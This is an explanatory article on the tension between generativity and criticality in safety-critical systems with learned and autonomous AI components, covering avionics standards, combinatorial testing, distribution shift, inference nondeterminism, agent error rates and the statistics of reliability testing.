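# Generativity and Criticality in Safety-Critical Systems with Autonomous AI

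## What are generativity and criticality, and why do they conflict?

*Generativity* is the capacity of a system to produce functions, uses or behaviour that its originators did not specify. *Criticality* is how severe the consequences are if a function fails, and hence how strictly its makers must develop and control it. A driverless car has a good deal of both. Its makers cannot list every street, roadwork, costume and loose animal it will meet, so they need it to act sensibly in situations they did not specify. It also moves at speed among pedestrians, so they need strong grounds for believing that it will not kill anyone. Engineers of aircraft, medical devices and power grids have usually handled high criticality by fixing what the system may do and then proving that it does so. A generative system undermines that method because nobody can list everything it may do.

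### Two kinds of generativity

The technical sense of "generativity" comes from an article on internet law, *The Generative Internet*, in which Zittrain (2006) tried to identify what was worth protecting in the personal computer and the internet. He defined generativity as a technology's "overall capacity to produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences", and divided it into four parts. Leverage is how much effort the technology saves. Adaptability is how many uses it has and how readily people can modify it for more. Ease of mastery is how little skill people need to use or modify it, and accessibility is how easily they can obtain it and the knowledge that goes with it. Paper does well on all four, and its uses range from children's drawings to wrapping fish. An aeroplane has high leverage but does poorly on the other three. It is expensive, hard to fly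 and hard to adapt to new purposes, and Zittrain also counts the risk of injury from a bad modification among the reasons it is not generative.

Zittrain's model case was the personal computer. Its makers separated hardware from software, so owners could load programs the manufacturer had never seen. It mattered much less whether outsiders could read or alter the operating system itself. Zittrain considered Windows highly generative even though it was closed, because outside programmers could use its interfaces to change nearly any part of what the machine did. Outside programmers produced useful things that a firm surveying its customers might have missed. His example is the spreadsheet, whose value is far from obvious to a company that sells adding machines. But a computer that runs strangers' programs will also run malicious ones. Zittrain feared that users would tire of this and turn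 to locked appliances. As a compromise, he suggested an operating system with a "safe" mode and an "experimental" mode that would confine suspect code to one zone of the machine.

Four years later, the information-systems researchers Youngjin Yoo, Ola Henfridsson and Kalle Lyytinen applied the idea to physical products in *The New Organizing Logic of Digital Innovation* (2010), which treated generativity as the dynamic, unbounded side of digital innovation. Once a car or a camera contains programmable parts, its device, network, services and content form layers that different firms can change separately. People who never coordinate can keep adding to the product after it is sold, and its designers no longer decide its final purpose.

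In both accounts the novelty comes from people. A looser usage, now common, covers any system that produces new output, structure or behaviour without input from its originator, so the source can be the machine. The two cases call for different safeguards, so they need different names. *Open generativity* means new functions that many loosely coordinated contributors add to a system, as on a software platform. An outside firm's parking app for a car's dashboard is an example. *Behavioural generativity* means new behaviour that the system itself produces through learning, open-ended output or its own planning, as when a car works out an unscripted way round a fallen tree.

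"Generative AI" is a separate term for a class of models that produce content such as text, images and program code. Such a model can supply behavioural generativity when its output steers a machine, and it can speed up open generativity when a contributor uses it to write the parking app. Other uses, such as drafting meeting notes at a carmaker, do not make the company's cars more generative.

Generativity also varies in degree and can differ between levels of the same system. A phone may run nearly any app but block every change to the software that controls its radio. Calling a system generative is therefore of little use to a safety engineer unless the description specifies at which level and for whom.

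### Criticality, safety, reliability and resilience

Criticality is a property of individual functions, and functions in the same machine can differ widely in it. A car's brakes, for example, are highly critical, while its music player is not. In avionics, the electronics and software aboard an aircraft, the since-superseded standard DO-178B sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers must meet 66 objectives in planning, development, verification and other areas for Level A software, but only 28 for Level D, where a failure would be minor.

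Three other words describe what the strictness is for. People often use them interchangeably, and arguments about AI go wrong when they do.

*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. *Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. A system can have one without the other. A level crossing whose barriers always close exactly ten seconds before a train arrives is reliable, but it is unsafe if the lorries on that road need fifteen seconds to clear the tracks. Making the barriers more reliable would not help, because the fault is in the specification. A lift that halts and clamps its brakes whenever two sensors disagree is safe, even if they disagree every week and the lift is too unreliable to get its passengers anywhere on time.

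Unlike many critical systems, the lift can stop without causing harm. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and losing its flight controls is itself the hazard, so reliability is a large part of their safety. A driverless car is somewhere in between because it can usually pull over, though not in every lane or at every speed.

*Resilience* is the ability to keep working through disturbances, or recover from them, including ones nobody planned for. A power grid that loses a line in a storm and reroutes the current within seconds is resilient. Resilience does not guarantee safety either. A grid that keeps re-energising a fallen cable to restore supply may start a fire.

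Generativity affects each of these properties differently. Reliability requires a specified function, so an engineer cannot count failures in behaviour that nobody specified. Safety requires only some agreement on what counts as unacceptable harm. "Do not hit a pedestrian" makes sense as a requirement even for a car that improvises all its manoeuvres, although showing that the car meets it may be extremely hard. Generativity might improve resilience, because a system that is not limited to the behaviours its designers listed might cope better with disturbances they left out. The claim that adaptability sometimes aids safety rests on this possibility.

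### Learned components and autonomous AI

A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules for handling each input. Engineers choose the data, the training procedure and the measure of success. A typical example is a camera system that recognises cyclists without any code that defines a cyclist.

Many developers stop training a component before release and freeze the result. A frozen component still has behavioural generativity in a modest sense, because no person chose its output for a new image and perhaps no person can predict it. It is not generative on images somebody has already tried, since the same image will always produce the same output if the surrounding software is deterministic. A component that keeps learning in service is more generative, because its output for the same image may be different next month.

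*Autonomous AI* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A model that marks suspicious patches on a skin scan for a doctor to examine is learned but not autonomous. A conventional airbag controller acts within milliseconds without a person's approval, but it follows written rules, and few people would call it AI. A driverless car is autonomous and has learned components that inform its actions.

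### How the conflict got its name

Nicolette Lakemond, a professor of industrial management at Linköping University in Sweden, and Gunnar Holmberg, who works both there and at Saab, examined generativity and criticality in a 2018 study of the avionics in Saab's fighter aircraft. They argued that the two seem to conflict because generativity makes it harder for a firm to keep the control that criticality requires. A firm that wants generativity opens its system to outsiders, and the more freely they work, the less the firm can control their process or its outcome. But a firm building critical systems follows procedures set by others, and it normally has to keep, or prove that it has, total control of the system in both normal and abnormal conditions.

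Earlier management research on platform control was mostly about control over a market. A platform's owner wants outside developers to enrich the platform without competing with it, and uses programming interfaces, access rules, trust and power to achieve this. *Criticality control* is control over a system exercised to preserve safety and similar properties. Some of the tools are the same. For example, an owner can refuse an app because it competes with the owner's own app or because it might crash the machine. But a platform owner that misjudges its market loses money and can adjust its rules later, while the maker of a flight-control system has to convince an authority before the system flies.

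Lakemond, Holmberg and Pettersson present this contrast as a main result of *Digital Transformation in Complex Systems*. They trace avionics from the 1950s, when engineers used digital technology only in experiments. It was later used for add-on functions, and then critical functions came to depend on it. In the current stage, the same systems combine add-on and critical functions. They argue that theories of platform strategy, which are built around market control, need to include generativity combined with criticality control.

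The 2018 argument concerns ways of working, and it does not show that one aircraft cannot contain both a generative part and a critical part. Saab handled the conflict by putting software of different criticality into isolated partitions on shared computers, so that outsiders could contribute to some of them. The conflict can be treated as an ordinary design problem of this kind as long as the critical function does not depend on the generative part, as when a carmaker isolates a parking app from the brakes. But Lakemond and colleagues also observe that generative digital technologies have become central to achieving critical properties, including safety. Where this is the case, isolation is not enough. A carmaker cannot isolate the component that detects pedestrians, for example, because the brakes need its output.

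The formulation is based only on the history of one firm, Saab, where one of its two authors works. The 2018 study claimed only that Saab's newest architecture might provide the conditions for meeting both demands, and it did not measure whether safety or the pace of new functions had improved. The formulation is best read as a well-informed way of framing the problem.

The same researchers have since moved from aircraft towards AI. Lakemond and Holmberg (2019), in *The Emergence of Complex Intelligent Systems and the Future of Management*, expected many of AI's benefits to come from within systems that combine software, electronics and mechanics, and whose complexity is "beyond human cognition". They used the Boeing 737 Max to argue that this complexity is a problem for managers as well as engineers. The case also shows that a function can become more critical while its classification stays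 the same. MCAS, a piece of flight-control software on that aircraft, began with little authority and a role only at the extremes of flight. The certified version had more authority and wider use, which made it highly critical, but nobody reclassified it.

Two later titles keep the original pair of terms. Linköping University's Youshan Yu wrote *Managing Generativity and Criticality* with Lakemond, Holmberg and Anna Yström in 2021. It is about "fluid boundaries" in complex intelligent systems, the group's name for complex systems in which AI becomes an integral part. *The quest for combined generativity and criticality in digital-physical complex systems* followed in 2022. The research group is called Nicer, and the university lists its themes as including managing safety-criticality together with generativity, and how human authority fits with system autonomy. The group's cases now include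 cars, cloud computing and personalised medicine as well as aviation. The work continues in Holmberg and Lakemond (2025), in *Dealing With Tensions in Increasingly Digitalized and Intelligent Complex Systems*, and in a 2026 doctoral thesis by Appu Balachandran, also at Linköping, on how engineers and project managers develop such systems.

### What autonomous AI adds

Much of the conflict is older than AI. Zittrain described the dangers of open generativity in 2006 with ordinary hand-written programs in mind. By the early 1990s, Saab's Gripen fighter was already too complex for any one person to grasp. Surprising behaviour does not require machine learning either, since conventional programs interact in ways their programmers did not foresee, and MCAS contained no learned component.

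Engineers treat unspecified behaviour in a conventional program as a defect and try to find and remove it. But they use learned components because these can produce useful behaviour that nobody specified. A carmaker, for example, trains a perception system because it cannot write rules for every cyclist, and it wants the system to generalise beyond its training examples. The same process produces both useful and dangerous generalisations, so the carmaker cannot simply remove all unspecified behaviour.

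Trained neural networks are also harder to review. DO-178B requires developers to trace high-level requirements to low-level ones, which helps reviewers connect what the aircraft must do to the program that does it. A trained neural network consists largely of numbers set during training, and reviewers usually can't trace an individual number to a requirement.

Autonomy removes a chance to check new behaviour before it happens. A carmaker can test, confine or reject an outside firm's app before it runs, but when the car's planning software composes a manoeuvre, nobody inspects it before the car performs it. The carmaker can test the planner on thousands of other manoeuvres and set limits it must not cross, but the company has to do both in advance, for situations it has not seen.

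A system can have some of these additions without the others. A skin-scan model that advises a doctor introduces unwritten rules, but a person still stands between its output and the patient, provided the doctor actually reviews that output. A driverless car in the middle lane of a motorway also relies on unwritten rules, but no one approves its next move and it has nowhere safe to stop.

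## Why are generative systems hard to predict and control?

Generative systems surprise their makers for several unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others. With open generativity, people who aren't coordinating add parts that nobody has tried together. With behavioural generativity, a learned component has no written specification and too many possible outputs to test, and an autonomous system can build on its own earlier mistakes.

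### Combinations

Suppose a carmaker lets owners install any selection from 40 optional software modules. Each module is either on or off, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible configurations. Testing one per second would take about 35,000 years, and a forty-first module would double the time. But there are only 780 pairs of modules, and many faults can arise from just one particular pair, such as two modules that both require exclusive use of the microphone.

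Nine tests are enough to check every pair of the 40 modules with both on, both off, and each on without the other, because a single test exercises all 780 pairs at once. The tester switches every module on in test 1, then switches each module on in three of the remaining eight tests, choosing a different three for each module. There are 56 ways to choose three tests from eight, which is enough for 40 modules. Every pair is on together in test 1. No two modules share the same three extra tests, so each is on at least once while the other is off. Any two modules are on in at most seven tests between them, so both are off in at least two. Eight tests can cover at most 35 modules, by a theorem from 1973 that *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) restates.

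The same nine tests can miss a fault that involves three modules. Suppose module A is on in tests 1, 2, 3 and 4, module B in tests 1, 5, 6 and 7, and module C in tests 1, 2, 8 and 9. At least one of them is on in every test, so the tester would miss a crash that happens only when all three are off. Any four modules have 16 on/off combinations, and nine tests can cover at most nine of them.

Testers can cover larger groups if they run more tests. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of 34 switches, for which 33 tests cover every combination of positions for any three switches, and 85 tests do the same for any four. But *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (2022) points out that the number of interactions grows exponentially with group size, so testers have to limit the size of the groups they cover.

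How many factors testers need to combine depends on how many factors real faults involve. The US standards institute NIST found that one or two factors caused most of the failures it examined, and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, nobody has found a failure that needed more than six. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) found that in train-control software, tests of all pairs of factors caught 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, and tests of all groups of four caught only 60%. Inserted faults may not resemble real ones, and the paper does not treat the result as conclusive. It suggests that tests might catch more faults if they took account of timing and the system's current state. Control software often depends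 on what happened a moment ago, which a list of on/off settings leaves out.

An untested interaction may do no harm for years. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, explains when such interactions lead to disaster in terms of two properties. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not intend and its operators cannot readily see or understand. It has *tight coupling* if its processes follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

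In the carmaker's case, two modules might together fill up a shared memory. If only the dashboard uses that memory, the screen goes blank and restarts. But if the memory also holds messages on their way to the brakes, the coupling is much tighter, and a half-second delay from the same interaction could kill someone.

Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation, because operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, while operators of a tightly coupled one need to follow strict procedures drilled in advance. Critics object that he gave no way of measuring complexity or coupling, so it is hard to say beforehand which systems his theory counts as prone to accidents. A plant that runs for decades without an accident does not refute the theory either. The theory is more useful for finding dangerous connections than for predicting accident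 rates.

A carmaker can reduce both properties. If it divides the 40 modules into four groups of ten, and no group can affect another, it has only 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 configurations to try, and the test rig can finish in just over an hour. This works only if the groups are fully isolated, and modules that share no memory may still share a battery or a distracted driver. To loosen the coupling, the carmaker can add spare memory and time, or give the brakes a control route that does not depend on the modules.

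### Uncoordinated contributors

The calculation above assumes that the 40 modules stay the same while the carmaker tests them. On an open platform, developers keep changing the modules, and nobody decides the order in which the changes arrive.

*Digitization and Phase Transitions in Platform Organizing Logics* (Sandberg, Holmström and Lyytinen, 2020) traces this process over more than 30 years at the engineering company ABB, whose automation platform controls heavy machinery in industries such as mining and pulp. The study draws on 23 interviews, 83 hours of observation and about 3,900 pages of documents. In 1983, ABB designed nearly all of the platform's components itself. A new version in 1992 used workstations and operating systems bought from other companies, and it gathered data from other suppliers' systems into one database. ABB could not get those suppliers to change their data formats,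 so it had to keep adapting its product to theirs.

In 1999 ABB introduced open programming interfaces and a scheme to certify compatible products. The number of certified products rose from 1,100 in 2002 to 35,000 a year later. Many of these were at the lowest level, which required only that information such as manuals be available digitally, and a manager in charge of the scheme said that nobody really knew what certification meant. The next version of the system, in 2003, ran only on Windows. This left ABB with fewer versions to maintain, but Microsoft now decided when updates came out. One customer had a substantial shutdown because a new version of the system was incompatible with the firmware on a circuit board in an old machine. The customer then decided to install only essential updates.

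Sandberg and his co-authors describe three abrupt "phase transitions" in this history. Each time, ABB added digital functions until some part of the design held back the rest, and replacing that part changed how the company developed and sold the whole platform. Changes that had seemed innocuous had large effects. The transitions look abrupt partly because the researchers marked off the phases by looking for radical changes. A financial crisis in 2002 also forced ABB to abandon some of its plans. The study has no accident rates, so we cannot judge from it whether the platform became less safe. It provides much better evidence that ABB lost control over how its components were designed and when they changed.

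An ABB manager told the researchers that testing all permutations of even 500 outside apps would be challenging. The method described above could cover every pair of apps with only 13 tests, if each app is either on or off. But if each developer updated its app once a month, one of the 500 would change about every hour and a half, and the test results would soon be out of date.

ABB responded by limiting what outsiders could access. It tested components and required updated software from its suppliers, and in 2017 it gave outside developers access to data extracted from the machinery rather than to the platform's services. An app that misreads a temperature log may still give bad advice, but it cannot directly operate a valve. Customers can also delay updates until they have tested them on a copy of the plant, but they then run software with known faults, including security faults, for longer.

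### Learned components

A tester can check a conventional program against its specification. If the specification requires the brakes to engage when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, any run in which they don't is a failure. A self-driving car as a whole also has a clear requirement not to hit anyone, but engineers have no written rule for what the component that recognises cyclists should output for each image.

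They use labelled examples instead. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites the slogan "data is the new specification". But a set of labelled images gives the right answers only for the images in it, and the car will encounter others.

Bensalem and his co-authors write the component's error in a way that makes the difficulty clear. In simplified notation:

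G = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Here x is a possible input, p(x) is the probability that it occurs in service, and e(x) is 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Summing p(x)e(x) over all inputs gives G, the probability of a wrong answer on a randomly chosen input from service. To calculate G exactly, engineers would need the right answer for every possible image and the probability of encountering that image on the road. They have neither, so they estimate G from a sample.

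That estimate goes wrong under *distribution shift*, when the inputs in service differ from those used for training and testing. Suppose a cyclist detector fails on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 5% in snow. If 1% of the test images show snow, its overall error rate is about 0.15%. If the carmaker then sells the car in a region where 30% of the images show snow, the rate rises to about 1.6%, though the detector has not changed. The engineers could estimate the error rate in snow because their test data included some, but they would have no estimate for a dust storm if they had never photographed one.

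Engineers cannot easily keep a learned model within the range of its training data, because that range is hard to define. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that a model cannot be trusted outside the range and gives two reasons why defining it is difficult. A camera image consists of so many numbers that every image is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel. Many projects also train on data that was collected for another purpose, without deciding which conditions it should cover. Existing methods therefore have difficulty determining whether a new image falls within the range of the training data.

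Engineers also cannot assume that a network will classify an image correctly because it looks familiar to a person. The committee gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which correctly classified a picture of a school bus but classified it as an ostrich after small changes to many of the pixels. The two pictures look identical to the human eye. AlexNet is very old by the field's standards, but the committee wrote in 2025 that newer networks were still difficult to defend against more sophisticated attacks.

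The committee also compared an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards require for some critical subsystems. It judged this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures measure different things, because a car sees the same cyclist in many successive frames and one wrong label need not cause a crash. Still, errors in successive frames may have the same cause, such as low sun, so a carmaker can't assume that the next frame will be labelled correctly.

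Mathematical proof has so far offered only limited help. According to Bensalem and colleagues, traditional verification methods already struggle with conventional programs of several thousand lines, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of parts. Methods designed for neural networks can show that small changes to an input will not alter the output, but only for small networks or when few of the input's values may change.

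Engineers can do more about the conditions in which the component works. They can narrow its operational design domain, for instance by not approving the car for snow, and deliberately collect data across the remaining conditions. Separate error rates for night, rain and low sun are more informative than one average. The National Academies committee wants systems to detect novelty, act cautiously when they meet it, and save the new examples for retraining. This should reduce the error over time, but each round of retraining produces a slightly different component, which may fail on images that the old one got right.

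### Open-ended output

A language model can produce almost any text, whereas a cyclist detector chooses from a short list of labels. Robotics researchers now use language models to plan a machine's actions. *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) surveys uses from navigation to motion planning. It warns that familiar faults such as made-up facts become more serious when the output moves a vehicle or a robotic arm. For example, a household robot might plan to put a hot pan on a shelf that does not exist.

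Randomness and unpredictability are different properties, although people often use the first to explain the second in generative models. A system is random if the same input can produce different outputs, and unpredictable if nobody can tell what it will do without running it. Lift doors that wait a random time between two and three seconds are predictable enough for practical purposes. A chess program with no randomness can still make a move that its programmer did not foresee.

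Language models usually have some deliberate randomness. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

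A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

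The variation came from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracts the huge number, it may get 0, but if it subtracts the huge number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference is normally tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can determine which one is chosen, and that choice affects all the text that follows.

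Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, another program for running language models.

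The Feynman experiment used one model and one question, and both answers about his birthplace were true. It measured variation in wording, which may or may not matter for safety. The effect can be more serious in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in those steps can lead to different reasoning and affect accuracy. Changing the number or version of processors can also alter responses.

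Removing randomness from a model's output lets engineers reproduce a failure and check whether a repair worked, but it doesn't make the response to a new input predictable. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 sequences of 20 words, and a model that gives a fixed response to each sequence can still give a terrible response to one that nobody has tried. To reduce the risk of such failures, designers have to restrict what the output can do. If a robot accepts only 12 approved actions from its language model, engineers can examine each action beforehand, although the model may still choose the wrong one. Designers can also put limits and monitors between the model and the machine.

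### Autonomous agents

An agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, can go wrong at every step. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time, any wrong step ruins the task, and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing two steps is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of completing 100 steps, it would have to fail at only about one step in 10,000.

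The 99% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any current model. The assumption that steps are independent is also wrong in several ways, some of which make the result too high and others too low.

The simple calculation is too pessimistic about agents that notice their mistakes. If the agent immediately catches and repairs nine out of ten wrong steps, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes the task about 90% of the time. Failures also tend to cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose the agent never fails on half of the tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it now completes about 57% of all tasks, including all of the easy ones and only 13% of the difficult ones.

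The calculation is too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely. An agent that misreads a patient's weight at step 3 may use the wrong figure in every later calculation, and each of those steps will look correct on its own. A second agent checking the first may not help much if both use the same model, since both may misread the same handwriting. The calculation also treats all wrong steps as equally bad, although an overdose is far more harmful than a misspelt file name.

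Errors can also start outside the agent's own reasoning. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to planning and coordination between agents at the top. For example, a memory fault might corrupt a model's numbers undetected, causing it to misclassify inputs systematically. An agent that used those classifications would carry the error into its plans. Failures can also spread downwards, as when poor planning overloads the hardware. The paper illustrates its framework with cases but does not measure how often such cascades happen. It is useful mainly as a reminder that an agent's steps have many shared causes of failure, which the 37% figure leaves out.

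Shorter chains of steps and checks between them make an agent more reliable. Suppose the agent in the original example stops after every ten steps, and a checker catches nine out of ten faulty blocks and sends the agent back to repeat them. The agent's chance of completing all 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%, with roughly one extra block of work. The checker needs to fail for different reasons from the agent, or it will pass the mistakes that matter. The agent must also be able to undo the faulty block. It can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a drug that has entered a patient's vein, so the checker must review that step before the agent takes it.

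## What must a safety-critical system prove, and what does a change do to the proof?

*Assurance* is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough. In conventional engineering, most of that confidence comes from understanding the system. Engineers write down what it must do, examine how it does it, and run tests to check for anything they missed. A learned component gives them much less to examine, so they must rely more on records of the system running without an accident. For the most critical functions, those records would have to be impossibly long, and after every change to the system, engineers have to ask how much of the record still applies.

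### The steps of conventional assurance

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the conventional process into eight steps. For an autopilot function that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude, the engineers first describe its environment, which includes the aircraft, the weather, the pilots and the ways each sensor can fail. Next they write the system requirements, such as staying within 100 feet of the chosen altitude. In the third step, hazard analysis, they search for circumstances that could lead to harm. They might ask what would happen if the function's output were late, wrong or missing, and realise that a wrong output could push the nose down when the aircraft is close to the ground.

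The engineers then write safety requirements for these hazards. One might be that the autopilot must compare two altitude sensors and disconnect if their readings differ by more than 200 feet. In the fifth step, requirements validation, the engineers check that the requirements cover every hazard they found. They often have to go back a step or two, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, a pilot might not notice that the autopilot has disconnected, so the engineers add a warning sound and go through the hazards again.

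The sixth step is to specify how the system will work, and the seventh is to build and verify it. Bloomfield and Rushby's longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), says verifiers must show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program satisfies the specification, and that anything else in the program is harmless. For example, a programmer who needs one trigonometric function may install a whole library, and someone must check that the rest of it can do no damage.

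Traceability makes this checking manageable. The engineers link the 200-foot rule to the more detailed requirements that follow from it, then to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that run those lines. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that the program implements the rule, or up from a puzzling line of code to find out why it exists. The eighth step brings all this together in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

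Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mostly on code reviews, automated program analysis and testing. They attribute the accidents to failures in requirements validation and the steps before it. For example, the engineers of the Boeing 737 MAX did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor.

### Software levels and standards

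A function's criticality determines how much of this work a developer must do. In aviation, DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011. It kept the five software levels but changed the number of objectives, which rose from 66 to 71 at Level A. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives that need an independent check |
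|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more of its objectives need an independent check. One of the two extra objectives concerns how thoroughly tests exercise each decision in the program. Suppose an aircraft raises the spoilers on its wings if its wheels are on the ground and either the throttle is idle or the pilot has pulled a lever. At Level A, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the result by itself, and four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this. In the first test, the wheels are on the ground, the throttle is idle and the pilot has not pulled the lever, so the spoilers rise. The second test differs from the first only in that the wheels are off the ground, and the third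 differs from the first only in that the throttle is open. The spoilers stay down in both. The fourth test repeats the third with the lever pulled, and the spoilers rise.

Separate rules for the whole aircraft set the target for how often failures may happen. A catastrophic failure must have a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour or less. A hazardous failure may be 100 times as likely, and a major one 10,000 times. The catastrophic limit comes from a requirement that nobody should expect such a failure in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at 100 million to a billion flights. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software at any level, although people often print these rates beside the software levels. A developer who meets all 71 objectives has good grounds for confidence in the program, but has not measured how often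 it fails.

Other industries have their own standards. IEC 61508 is the general one for electronic safety systems. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) says it generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment. Under the standard, engineers estimate risk and reduce it until it is acceptable, whereas earlier they looked for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fixed it. The standard has four safety integrity levels, and the National Academies committee suggests that traffic lights might need the lowest.

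ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Carmakers rate each hazardous event by how severe it is, how often the car is exposed to it, and how well people can control the outcome. The standard covers faults, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing is broken but the function is not good enough for the situation, as when a working camera cannot make out a cyclist against a low sun. Two newer documents deal with autonomy and AI more directly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as an extension of both car standards to AI components, and UL 4600 as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind a safety claim for an autonomous vehicle.

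### Which steps do learned components break?

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, machine learning makes the sixth and seventh steps difficult, because engineers do not know in detail how a learned model will work in any particular case. Foundation models, which developers train for a wide range of uses, make the first five steps difficult as well. A developer who doesn't know whether a model will summarise emails or control a chemical plant cannot list the hazards.

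Some conventional evidence, such as test coverage, is still easy to collect for a neural network but is no longer very informative. The program that runs the network is mostly a short series of multiplications and additions, repeated with different numbers. Processing a single photograph may run every line, so a developer can truthfully report complete test coverage without knowing whether the network recognises cyclists. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measures from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it, and argue that AI evaluation lacks theories to connect the two.

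Learned components also make it harder to limit retesting after a change. An engineer who lowers the 200-foot rule to 150 feet can follow the links from that rule to the tests that depend on it and repeat only those. Retraining a network can change millions of numbers at once that have no such links, so the engineer has little basis for skipping any test.

Bloomfield and Rushby see three ways AI assurance might go wrong. First, it may address the wrong risks. They think the commitments that governments and AI companies made around the 2024 Seoul summit concentrated too much on malicious use of very powerful future models and too little on ordinary mistakes by AI inside everyday products, where a small harm can become intolerable when millions of copies repeat it. Second, the techniques may be too weak for the risks they do address. Developers mainly use methods such as red-teaming, in which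 people try to provoke bad behaviour, and then adjust the model. The company and government frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined did not mention the usual engineering remedy for a weak component, which is to add another part that compensates for it. The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal was an exception, but it covered only three of the eight steps and left out hazard analysis. Third, assessors may fail to explain to the people who deploy a system why they consider it safe, and in what conditions.

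The paper argues from experience with other critical systems and did not test any AI assurance method. Its criticisms of particular frameworks also apply to those of early 2025. The objection to weak techniques is the most serious for cars and aircraft because it can be quantified.

### How long must a system run without failing?

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(-rt). An assessor who wants to show that the rate is below r can choose a test so long that any worse system would probably fail it. If C is the confidence the assessor wants, the test must satisfy

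e^(-rt) = 1 - C

and therefore

t = -ln(1 - C) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r per hour takes about 3/r hours of testing without a failure, because -ln(0.05) is about 3. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, that is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

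The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the tested system has a 95% probability of being safe.

Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software in 1993, long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argued that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical programs. They also argued that using two separately written programs would not solve the problem, because programmers can make the same mistake in both. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each program's own failure rate takes 300,000 hours, which is feasible with enough copies. But showing that the failures are independent is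 as hard as the original problem.

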